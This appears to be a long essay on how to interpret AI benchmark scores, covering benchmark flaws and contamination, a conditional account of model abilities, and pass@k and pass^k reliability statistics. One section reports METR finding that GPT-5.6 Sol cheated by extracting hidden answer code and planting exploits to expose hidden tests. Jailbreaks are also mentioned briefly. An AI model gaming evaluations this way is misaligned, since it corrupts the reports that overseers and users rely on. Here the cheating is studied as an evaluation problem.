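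OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. One problem's tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail unless the model happened to choose that name. The audit covered only this difficult subset, but the flawed problems still amount to about 82 of the benchmark's 500. A perfect programmer who had never seen the tests might therefore not score much above 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%.

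Some models seem to have been exposed to information that helped them solve the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the problem didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the possibility that a later release of the software might have introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the wording of some problems or the original programmers' solutions. Gemini could do so given only a problem's identification number.

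OpenAI isn't a neutral judge. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that contamination can make competitors look better, so the company may have had a strategic reason to discredit the benchmark, but its own model had also memorised solutions. A more serious problem is that OpenAI doesn't estimate how many percentage points memorisation added, because a model that can recite a solution might also have been able to find it unaided.

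OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken. For 9.4% of the problems, the fault that reviewing engineers cited most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. This is a difficulty even for the strict view, because when a model passes one of these items, the evaluator knows only that its code passed the tests, not that it solved the problem.

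### Scores do predict other scores

A pass rate helps somewhat in predicting results on items outside its own benchmark, so it is evidence about more than the tested items. Zhou and colleagues combined their demand ratings with models' past results and predicted success better than chance, even on whole benchmarks that the predictor had never seen. Saxon and colleagues accept that a score often predicts results on similar tests of the same task. This pattern is regular enough that researchers may suspect contamination when a model breaks it.

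*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Models that ranked high on one benchmark for a capability such as reasoning usually ranked high on the others, including those for a different capability (summarisation was an exception). The researchers also hid a fifth of the results for pairs of benchmarks and tried to predict them from the rest, once assuming a single ability for both benchmarks and once assuming a separate ability for each. For pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, assuming separate abilities improved the AUROC by only about 0.01 on average.

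The strict view also seems to rule out too many inferences. If nobody may draw conclusions about untested cases, a driving examiner is wrong to license a learner for all roads after watching her drive on a few, and so is anyone who trusts a plumber because of previous jobs. The strict view would then be a general doubt about learning from experience, with no special relevance to benchmarks.

Driving examiners know that learners acquire the skill in similar ways and, from long experience, that those who pass usually cope on other roads. But a correlation found in one population may not hold in another. Among schoolchildren, for instance, a vocabulary test may predict reading comprehension well. If one child spends a week memorising the words on the test, her score will go up but her reading won't improve much. A model that has trained on a benchmark is like this child, so the correlation among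 other models is a poor guide to what its score means.

The tested tasks also belong to a larger population of similar tasks. McCoy and colleagues suspected that any set of sentence pairs collected from crowd workers, such as MNLI, would encourage the same shortcuts. If they were right, a high MNLI score would have predicted high scores on other such sets, and an evaluator who checked only those would have concluded that the ability was real. The prediction would have failed only on the kinds of sentences that crowd workers seldom wrote.

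The results of Desai and colleagues have a similar limitation. Every model and every item appeared in the data they used to make predictions, so they were filling gaps in a table rather than predicting results on a new task. Their other findings suggest that scores on different benchmarks are related partly for reasons other than the abilities the benchmarks are named after. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing a scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than sharing a subject did. One widely used test of social bias includes questions such as which of two people is strong, when the text doesn't say. Models' rankings on this test were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks, perhaps because a model can fail it through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

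None of this shows that predictions fail outside the original population. *On the Measure of a Model* found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, weren't reliably the ones people preferred in LMArena, where users compare chatbots' answers. But people may prefer an answer for its tone, so this is weak evidence that the puzzles measure nothing useful. The strict view is right that a score can't by itself justify a claim about other tasks, but it would be wrong to conclude that no further evidence could.

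### What an evaluator may say

On the strict view, the researcher can report that 12 of 20 runs succeeded, specify the problems and conditions, and say that one model solved more of these problems than another. They can also refute sweeping claims. One failure shows that a model doesn't solve every contest problem on every attempt, and one verified solution shows that the problem isn't beyond all machines. For the navigating agent, the evaluators can report 50 successes in the first 100 trials and 1,000 in the 1,000 easy ones, which is more informative than the combined rate of 95%.

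A milder version of the view also allows inferences from a random sample to the collection it came from. Suppose an airline draws 500 questions at random from the 10,000 that customers asked last year, and its chatbot answers 400 of them correctly. The airline can be 95% confident that the chatbot would have answered between about 77% and 83% of all 10,000 questions correctly under the same conditions. It can't draw the same conclusion about next year's questions, particularly if its policies change.

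Bean and colleagues go slightly further and consider GSM8K, a popular set of mathematical word problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on grade school mathematics questions, even though its items aren't a random sample of such questions. Its makers worked to vary the problems, and human annotators tested them. Bean and colleagues want a clearer argument for interpreting the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

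## The view that a capability is reliable success when the model tries

An evaluator who wants to claim more than a pass rate can look at why the model passed or failed. Suppose one model fails a contest problem because it replies that it doesn't help with exams, and another passes because the problem and its solution were in its training text. Both results are poor evidence of how good the models are at mathematics.

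Harding and Sharadin proposed an account in 2024 meant to handle both cases. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They call this the conditional analysis of model abilities, after the conditional analysis of what people can do. They accept that the human version has well-known problems, such as Austin's putt, and borrow only the idea that an ability claim contains an "if".

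### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin begin with a deliberately crude test. An evaluator gives a model one query and concludes that the model has the ability if it succeeds and doesn't if it fails. They think a better account has to meet three requirements.

This view requires success to be reliable. An imaginary program called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of printing any answer a language model could print, so it will occasionally be right, but it has almost no abilities. More reliable success should therefore count as stronger evidence of a capability.

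The account also has to separate competence from performance, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Kevin, the expert on Ming vases, performs worse in bad light but is no less competent. Similarly, a model often does better if the prompt includes worked examples, and a "jailbreak" prompt can get it to answer questions its safety training normally makes it refuse. Harding and Sharadin think these prompts change how well the evaluator draws out the capability, not the capability itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A child may fail because the wording of the question confuses her. A model that has only learned to continue text may be unable to answer in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still show the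 competence.

The last requirement is that coincidental success earns no credit. Kevin might sort a set of vases correctly because he has already seen them all with their labels, or because he is separating battered vases from well-kept ones and the forgeries happen to be battered. The systems that judged sentence pairs by matching words succeeded in much the same way. Harding and Sharadin also give an example from arithmetic. A user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34 and gets 57. Another user tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, asks the same question, and also gets 57. Neither correct answer is evidence that the model can add.

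A simpler account would meet the first two requirements, but models would have too many capabilities under it. On this account, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. A prompt that contained all the answers would be one such set of conditions, so a model that could copy would count as able to do almost anything. Harding and Sharadin suspect that most machine learning researchers assume something like this account.

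### What counts as trying

Their own definition adds a condition. A model M is able to do A if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across queries:

if doing A is the aim that best explains M's output, then M succeeds in doing A.

Harding and Sharadin say for short that the model is "trying" to do A, but they don't claim that it has intentions or a will. An explanation in terms of an aim is good, on their view, if it correctly predicts what the model would do in slightly different situations. This leads to a behavioural test with two parts:

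- If the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters to A, the output changes.
- If the evaluator changes the input in a way that doesn't matter to A, the output stays the same.

Suppose a model answers 57 when asked only for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should give a different answer to 24 + 34 and the same answer to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to output 57 fails the first part of this test, because it also answers 57 to 24 + 34. A model instructed to pick a random number will probably fail the second, because it is likely to pick a different number when the evaluator rewords the question. A model can pass both parts with wrong answers, so the test allows for a model that tries to add and fails.

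The test is one step in a protocol for evaluators:

1. Decide what counts as doing A, and prepare many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Run every query through the model.
4. Discard the outputs on which the model wasn't trying to do A, using a test chosen in advance.
5. Conclude that the model can do A if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions. Otherwise, conclude that it can't.

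### How the protocol changes the number

Suppose a researcher gives a model one run at each of 100 contest problems. It refuses 40, solves 54 and gets 6 wrong. The pass rate is 54%. If the researcher discards the refusals and the other 60 outputs all pass the test for trying, the success rate is 54 / 60, or 90%. The two figures are related by

P(success) = P(try) × P(success given try)

0.54 = 0.60 × 0.90

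as long as the model never succeeds without trying. Harding and Sharadin think that different prompts affect different parts of this product. Worked examples partly help the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes its attempts more successful. If worked examples raised the number of attempts to 90 and changed nothing else, the pass rate would rise to 81% without any change in how well the model does when it tries.

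The 90% success rate comes from 60 attempts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%. If the model had refused 90 problems and solved 9 of the other 10, the rate would still be 90%, but the interval would run from about 60% to 98%. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming much about a capability when the model tries to answer only a narrow range of queries.

Those intervals also assume that the attempted problems are typical of all 100, but the model may have refused the hardest ones. Without that assumption, the researcher can conclude only that the model's success rate on the full set would be between 54%, if it would have failed every problem it refused, and 94%, if it would have solved them all. Running the same prompts again wouldn't narrow this range if the model kept refusing the same 40 problems.

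The 54% still matters to anyone who has to use the model as it is, since a refusal doesn't help a student who needs an answer tonight. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) distinguishes capability, the hidden property that explains and predicts success, from propensity. When people care about what a model will actually do, Harding and Sharadin likewise recommend reporting how often it tries.

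### Runs in which the model cheated

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced a similar choice in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon is roughly how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose details of the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than it had for any other public model tested with the same software.

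The estimate depends heavily on how these runs count:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

A model that copies out the expected answer isn't trying to solve the task in Harding and Sharadin's sense, so their protocol favours discarding the run, which leads to the 71-hour figure. But discarding a run treats it as no evidence about whether the model could have done the task honestly, and a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do. Counting the run as a failure avoids giving credit for those tasks, but is too harsh if the model cheated because cheating was quicker.

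Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this changed none of its conclusions. In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks.

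Longer tasks would help with the missing data, but not with deciding what to discard. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator following Harding and Sharadin would therefore look for instructions that lead GPT-5.6 Sol to attempt the long tasks honestly, and measure its success with those instructions.

### Mistakes that look like something else

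Refusals and stolen answers are fairly easy to recognise as non-attempts. Wrong answers are harder to classify, and the behavioural test can misclassify them.

Suppose a model tries every sum and gets 60% right however the question is worded, but never gives the same wrong answer twice. The evaluator asks for each sum in two wordings and keeps an answer only if it stays the same. If the two results are independent, both are right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases. In the other 64% the answers differ, so the evaluator concludes that the model wasn't trying and discards them. Every remaining answer is right, so the model seems to succeed whenever it tries, even though it tried every sum and got 40% wrong in each wording.

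Consistent mistakes cause a different problem. Consider a model that adds each column of digits but never carries. It gets 23 + 34 right, because that sum needs no carrying, but it answers 52 instead of 62 for 27 + 35. It may be trying to add and failing, or it may be succeeding at another task, adding without carrying. The second explanation predicts its answers better, so the evaluator would have to discard the 52 as well. If a child wrote 52, a teacher would call it a failed attempt at addition, because the child obviously meant to add. An evaluator has less evidence of what a model is trying to do, and could redescribe almost any consistent error as success at another task.

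Harding and Sharadin say their test is only one way of applying the definition and won't always be adequate. It can't distinguish two capabilities that lead to the same outputs in every condition. Really understanding language and being sensitive to which words occur together might be two such capabilities. The test also requires changes to the input that don't matter to the task. For translation, there may be no such changes, since any change to a sentence can change how to translate it. Even when the test applies, more than one explanation may fit the model's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin suggest evaluators may need to look inside the model and intervene on what it computes.

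When a model's mistakes are scattered, an evaluator may be able to tell whether it is trying by judging a large set of outputs together instead of one at a time. If 60% of the answers are correct sums and the rest follow no pattern, the best explanation of the whole set is that the model is trying to add. The evaluator would then count every answer as an attempt and report a 60% success rate. This method doesn't help with a model that never carries digits, because its answers do follow a pattern.

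### A specific ability, or a narrow one?

Evaluators often want to know what a model can do in one particular product. Harding and Sharadin introduce "deployment-specific" abilities for this purpose. To test for one, the evaluator uses only queries that the model will meet in that product, and varies only the conditions that can vary there. For a chatbot on a website, that usually means the user's prompt. If a model has only memorised the answers to certain questions, and its users never ask any others, it has the deployment-specific ability but lacks the wider one.

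Harding and Sharadin call this a specific ability, using a term from Mandelkern and colleagues. But a specific ability in the philosophers' sense belongs to a particular occasion, and Kevin keeps his ability overnight, when the auction house is closed and there is no vase to look at. He has a general ability with a narrow range or, in Kittle's terms, an ability whose definitional circumstances include only familiar vases.

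Their other example, an imagined perfect content filter for harmful outputs, is closer to the tennis player without a racquet. Like the filter on mathematical answers, it only masks the model's general ability, so the model lacks the deployment-specific ability. Here the model lacks an opportunity, not competence over a wider range. But the filter stays on from one query to the next, so the claim is about the whole deployment rather than a single occasion.

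The label affects what evidence an evaluator needs. If the auctioneer only wanted to know whether Kevin could judge this vase now, it would be right to examine a single occasion. (Even then, a wrong answer might not show that Kevin lacked the ability, since Storrs-Fox's framework allows that Austin's golfer could miss a putt he had the specific ability to hole.) But the auctioneer wants to rely on Kevin all year, which requires testing him on a sample of the vases that will come in, and running a new test if the auctioneer starts buying from strangers.

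### Models that never try

The account works least well for a model that never tries. Companies often adjust their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards output that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin think this usually makes a model less likely to try to produce, for example, hate speech, without removing the ability. The training changes the model relatively little, a small amount of further training can undo it, and jailbreaks can get around it.

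They then imagine training that works perfectly, so that no prompt can get the model to try to produce hate speech. Most people would say that such a model can't produce it, even though it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Lehrer's example of the man with the red candies raises the same problem, because whatever prevents the act also prevents the attempt.

Harding and Sharadin reply that they aren't sure the "if" sentence is definitely true or false of such a model, because their notion of trying is so thin. If it is true, they can adopt the repair that Mandelkern and colleagues proposed for people, and require that the model have an available action that would bring about the result. They suggest measuring an action's availability by the model's probability of producing text that counts as performing it. A perfectly trained model has practically no chance of producing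 hate speech, so the action isn't available and the model lacks the ability.

This also rules out the trivial sense in which any model could solve a contest problem by printing "204", since that action is hardly available to a model that almost never prints that number. But the fix seems to make capability equivalent to the pass rate again. If solving the problem just means printing 204, the availability of that action is the probability that the model prints it on a given run, and every refusal lowers that probability. For the model with 40 refusals, the average availability of a right answer would be about 54%, the same pass rate that the account was supposed to correct.

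A simpler problem is that a model that never tries meets the condition automatically when "if" is read in its plain logical sense, because the model has no failed attempts. UNIFORM never tries to do anything, so it would have every capability. Jaster avoids this result for people by requiring at least one relevant case in which the person intends to act. Harding and Sharadin could similarly require a minimum number of attempts, which would fit their warning about narrow ranges of queries.

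On this view, a model's failure to try under the conditions tested doesn't show that it is unable to do the task. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes one case that allows a firmer conclusion. If a model can't tell two inputs apart, and no response is correct for both, it must get at least one of them wrong. This would happen if a tokeniser turned two sums with different answers into the same list of tokens. But a model that can tell the inputs apart may still not use the difference, so a failed test doesn't show that it is unable to succeed.

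### The most favourable conditions

The definition requires success under only one set of background conditions, so an evaluator should look for the best set. Harding and Sharadin apply this to comparisons between models. They object to the use of the same style of prompt for every model in HELM, a large evaluation project, because one prompt may hinder some models more than others. They would give each model the prompt that suits it best. To exclude prompts that simply contain the answers, they rely on the test of whether the model is trying.

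That test doesn't rule out luck in the search for prompts. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on ten problems each, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. The chance that at least one prompt will score 80% or more is about two in three. The evaluator can guard against this by choosing the best prompt on one set of problems and measuring success on new ones. A search that finds no good prompt is also weaker evidence than step 5 of the protocol suggests, because an untried prompt might work better.

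Under this definition, a model that can add only when the prompt follows one exact template counts as able to add, so a capability can be very local in the sense introduced earlier. *Just aware enough*, which applies the account to robots and other artificial systems, sets a stricter standard. Success must still be reliable and non-coincidental, and must also extend across a battery of tasks and varied conditions, such as different lighting and obstacles for a system that navigates. The paper also treats ability as a matter of degree, which depends on how consistent, robust and flexible the system's success is.

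Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, adopt a different part of the account. They ask evaluators to identify exactly which system they tested and to describe its background conditions, including temperature, tools and limits on computation. Like Harding and Sharadin, they treat a prompt as a template that turns a query into an input. Their framework has no separate step for deciding whether the model was trying, so an evaluator could follow it fully and still report 54% for the model that refused 40 problems.

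### How often is "reliably"?

Harding and Sharadin don't say how often a model must succeed to count as reliable. They think it depends on the capability, and that a single situation in which a model does something harmful, such as producing hate speech, may be cause for concern. By that standard, the model with 54 successes in 60 attempts is far above the threshold for a dangerous skill, but may fall well short of the one for checking prescriptions.

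The choice of what counts as "reliably" can reverse the order of two models. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses an invented example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. In one version, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none. In another, it solves nine tasks on some attempts but no task on all four. Both versions would have a pass rate of 60% if the second solved six tasks three times each and three tasks twice. The first version could then do more tasks if "reliably" means on every attempt (six against none), but the second could do more if it means on at least half the attempts (nine against six). An evaluator who ran each task only once, as Harding and Sharadin's protocol allows, couldn't tell the two apart.

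## Whether failures belong to particular tasks or to particular attempts

A model that fails 40% of a benchmark's tasks might fail the same ones on a second run, or different ones. If it fails the same ones, the failures belong to those tasks, and retrying them won't help. If it fails different ones, the failures belong to particular attempts, and another attempt at any task might succeed. We can't tell which is happening from a pass rate based on one attempt per task.

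### Three models that score 60%

Suppose three models take the same large benchmark. Model A always solves the same 60% of the items and never solves the rest. Model B solves every item with probability 0.6. Model C solves half the items with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. All three have an expected pass rate of 60%.

The models come apart when an evaluator runs each item eight times. The evaluator can report pass@8, for which one success is enough, or pass^8 (read "pass hat eight"), the chance that all eight runs at an item succeed, averaged over the items. If pᵢ is the model's success probability on item i and the runs are independent, then for k runs

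pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

pass^k = average of pᵢ^k

| Model | Success probability on each item | Pass rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on 60% of items, 0 on 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0.6 on every item | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| C | 0.9 on half, 0.3 on half | 60% | 97.1% | 21.5% |

A programmer with good tests might prefer B, because she can run it eight times and keep whichever program passes. An airline whose chatbot issues refunds can't do that, because every attempt changes a customer's account. The airline might prefer A, once it knows which requests A handles correctly.

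The models also have different abilities. A has the specific ability to solve an item whenever it receives one of the 60% it solves, and never has that ability on the other 40%. B has a fallible ability on every item, like Austin's golfer with his putts. On Mandelkern's account of chance and ability, there is a 60% chance on each run that B is able to solve the item it receives. If succeeding three times in ten is enough for a fallible ability, C has one on every item. Otherwise, it has one on only half of them.

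The average doesn't determine the success probability on any single item, so we can't use it to tell which of these descriptions is right. B has a 60% chance of solving any given problem. For A, 60% is only the chance of success on a problem picked at random by someone who doesn't know which ones A can solve.

### One run per item and two

Suppose the evaluator draws items at random from a large collection and runs each one once. For all three models, each run succeeds with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The results therefore have the same statistical pattern, and testing more items won't reveal a difference.

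If each item is run twice, the two runs agree when both succeed or both fail. On an item with success probability p, this happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². The runs agree on 100% of items for model A, 52% for B and 70% for C. With 100 items, these differences are usually enough to tell the models apart.

However, the evaluator has to compare the runs item by item. If B takes a benchmark of 1,000 items twice, its two scores will typically differ by only about two percentage points, even though nearly half the items will switch between success and failure. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reported a similar pattern after testing models on programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score of all the models but the least consistent results on individual tasks.

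Two runs per item don't determine a model's pass@8 or pass^8. Suppose a fourth model, D, never solves 20% of the items and solves each of the others with a probability of 0.75. Like C, it has a pass rate of 60%, and its runs agree on 70% of items. But its pass@8 is 80% and its pass^8 is 8%, compared with 97.1% and 21.5% for C. Two runs per item are enough to estimate the average success probability and how much it varies across items, but estimating pass^8 without further assumptions takes at least eight runs.

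Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k and gave unbiased estimators for both measures. For an item with c successes in K runs, they are

pass@k = 1 − (K − c choose k) / (K choose k)

pass^k = (c choose k) / (K choose k)

where "K choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs out of K. The evaluator then averages over the items. In the invented mathematics test, the model solved the geometry problem in two of five runs. There are ten ways to pick two of those runs. One pair contains both successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.1. Three pairs contain no success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.7. It would be simpler to square the observed success rate of 0.4, but that gives 0.16 for pass^2, and estimates made this way are too high on average. The observed rate is sometimes above the true one and sometimes below it, and squaring exaggerates the high values more than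 it reduces the low ones.

Over many runs, the growth of pass@k depends mainly on the hardest items. If a model can sometimes solve an item, with probability p on each run, the chance that all k runs fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Across a whole benchmark, the share of unsolved items can shrink much more slowly. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected share still unsolved after k runs is 1/(k + 1), so it takes 99 runs to reduce it to 1%. If every item had a 60% chance of success on each run, it would take about five.

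*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a general version of this result. Under mild conditions, the negative logarithm of pass@k falls in proportion to k^−b if and only if the density of success probabilities p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). When pass@k is close to 1, its negative logarithm is roughly the share of items still unsolved. A slow, steady rise in pass@k is therefore a sign that the model has a small but nonzero chance of solving many hard items.

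### Variance between and within items

Statisticians describe the difference between A and B by dividing the variance of a result into two parts. The variance between items, σ_b², measures how much the success probability pᵢ differs from item to item. The variance within items, σ_w², is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and measures how much results vary when the model repeats the same item. For results scored 0 or 1, the two add up to the pass rate times one minus the pass rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

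Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this division to benchmark scores. If an evaluator draws n items at random and runs each K times, the variance of the score is

Var(score) = (σ_b² + σ_w²/K) / n

The last two columns of the table give the square root of this variance, the standard error, for 100 items.

| Model | Variance between items | Variance within items | Standard error, one run each | Standard error, eight runs each |
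|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0 | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| B | 0 | 0.24 | 4.9 points | 1.7 points |
| C | 0.09 | 0.15 | 4.9 points | 3.3 points |

Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from variation within items. They make B's score much more precise but don't make A's any more precise, because repeating an item that A always solves yields no new information.

To estimate the variance within items, the evaluator takes each item's observed success rate p̂ and averages

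K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

With one run per item, K − 1 is zero, so the variance within items cannot be estimated. With two runs, the estimate is half the share of items on which the runs disagree, so B's 48% disagreement gives 0.24. Subtracting 1/K of the estimated variance within items from the variance of the observed rates gives the variance between items.

The formula for the score's variance assumes that the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on other items from the same collection. If the evaluator cares only about the items in the benchmark, the variance between items doesn't count, and the score's variance is σ_w²/(nK), which is zero for A.

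Treating 800 runs on 100 items as 800 independent results is a mistake, whether the question is about new items or the same items. It gives a standard error of 1.7 points for every model. For A, the correct standard error is 4.9 points for new items and zero for the same items.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors on real models. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and repeated this with a second prompt. Intervals that treated all the runs as independent were typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems. With intervals corrected for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

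### John's 70% chance

Psychologists encountered the same ambiguity in tests of people. Item response theory gives a test-taker of a given ability some chance of answering an item correctly, but it doesn't specify what that chance describes. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) discusses two readings that Paul Holland distinguished in 1990. Its example is John, whose intelligence is two standard deviations below average and who has a 0.70 chance of correctly answering "2 + 2 = …".

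On the stochastic subject reading, John's 70% chance means that he would get the item right about 70% of the time if he could face it afresh many times. On the repeated sampling reading, it means that 70% of people at John's level would certainly answer correctly and the other 30% would certainly answer wrongly, so John's own answer is not random. The variation is within each person on the first reading, as B's is within each item, and between people on the second, as A's is between items.

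If everyone takes the test once, both readings predict the same results. Many psychologists move from one to the other by assuming local homogeneity, which means that each person's own chance of success equals the share of similar people who succeed. Borsboom and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't follow from the rest of the theory, and conclude that the usual models explain differences between people but tell us almost nothing about what happens inside any one person. In 2015 Naftali Weinberger objected that if an underlying ability causes anything, it must do so within individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits him with showing how strong these models' assumptions are.

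When item response theory assigns a 90% chance of success on an item to models of a certain ability, this could mean that each model would fail the item one time in ten, or that nine in ten of the models always solve it and the rest never do. In the second case, a company that had bought one of the failing models would get no benefit from retrying.

### Mr. Brown's memory

Local homogeneity cannot be tested in people because they learn, get tired and remember their earlier answers, so nobody can take a test repeatedly as if for the first time. Classical test theory has the same problem, since it defines a true score as the average over repeated, independent tests.

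Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick dealt with this in their 1968 textbook by borrowing a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) quotes and analyses it. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, "washes his brains", and asks him again. Mr. Brown isn't sure what he thinks, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. After many rounds, the proportion of favourable answers is his probability of giving one. The brainwashing serves only to make the answers independent, so that it makes sense to speak of a long-run frequency for one person.

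An evaluator can give a language model the same item repeatedly without earlier attempts affecting later ones, because each new conversation starts from the same parameters and retains nothing from previous attempts unless the product stores memories between conversations. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that people can't completely forget their previous thoughts, whereas a language model can give independent answers to the same question. Evaluators can therefore test local homogeneity by running several models of about the same estimated ability 50 times each on one item and checking whether every model succeeds about 70% of the time or some always succeed and others never do.

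Evaluators sometimes don't need to repeat the item. If a model answers in a single token, without reasoning first, its success probability is the probability it assigns to the correct token. Evaluators may be able to read that probability directly, which they can't do with a person like Mr. Brown. Miller recommends this method where possible.

The resetting isn't always perfect. A company may return a stored answer instead of running the model again, or change the model between runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues warn that either would violate their assumption of independent runs, and they could not rule out either possibility.

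### What repeated runs have found

The first well-known results of this kind came from τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, models that act by using software tools. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a lamp or change a flight. The agent talks to the customer and edits the shop's or airline's database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the information they asked for. Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, the best model they tested in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was under 25%.

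If all of GPT-4o's failures had belonged to particular tasks, its pass^8 would have been 61%. If they had belonged only to attempts, with the same chance of failure on every task, it would have been about 2%. GPT-4o was between the two, not far from model C. But some of the variation may have come from the simulated customer. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the customer at 1, so the customer could phrase the same request differently each time.

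Newer systems also fall between the two extremes. *GRADUS* (2026) reports results for τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and *TRACE* (2026) reports them for CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers Thinkingbox, a test of business tasks such as updating records. The last column of the table shows what pass^k would be if the model had the same chance of success on every task. If all failures belonged to particular tasks, pass^k would equal the average success rate.

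| Model and benchmark | k | Average success | pass^k | pass^k with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench (retail) | 8 | 61% | under 25% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2, τ²-bench | 3 | 86% | 76% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, τ²-bench | 3 | 90% | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, CAR-bench | 3 | 76% | 60% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5, Thinkingbox | 20 | 67% | 48% | under 0.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Thinkingbox | 20 | 58% | 47% | under 0.1% |

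The Thinkingbox results are the most informative, because each model attempted each of the 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 tasks every time, 106 never, and the other 160 some of the time. Given its average success rate of 66.5%, about 62% of its failed runs were on tasks it never solved. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 102 tasks every time and 58 never. Its average was fairly close, at 59.2%, but only about 28% of its failed runs were on tasks it never solved. Opus 5 is therefore more like model A, and Sonnet 4.6 more like model C. Sonnet 4.6 also solved more tasks at least once, 449 compared with 401 for Opus 5.

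A model that fails a task 20 times may still be able to solve it. A model with a 5% chance of success would fail 20 times in a row more than a third of the time, and 20 straight failures only make a success rate above about 14% implausible. Opus 5 might therefore eventually solve some of the 106 tasks. Wang examined results from about 1,000 runs per question on 500 mathematics problems and found that even weak models had some chance of success on most of the questions they usually got wrong.

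A model can score higher than another on average but succeed less consistently. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best has reason to choose Opus 5.5, but Astra may be better for someone who has to rely on a single attempt at a familiar task.

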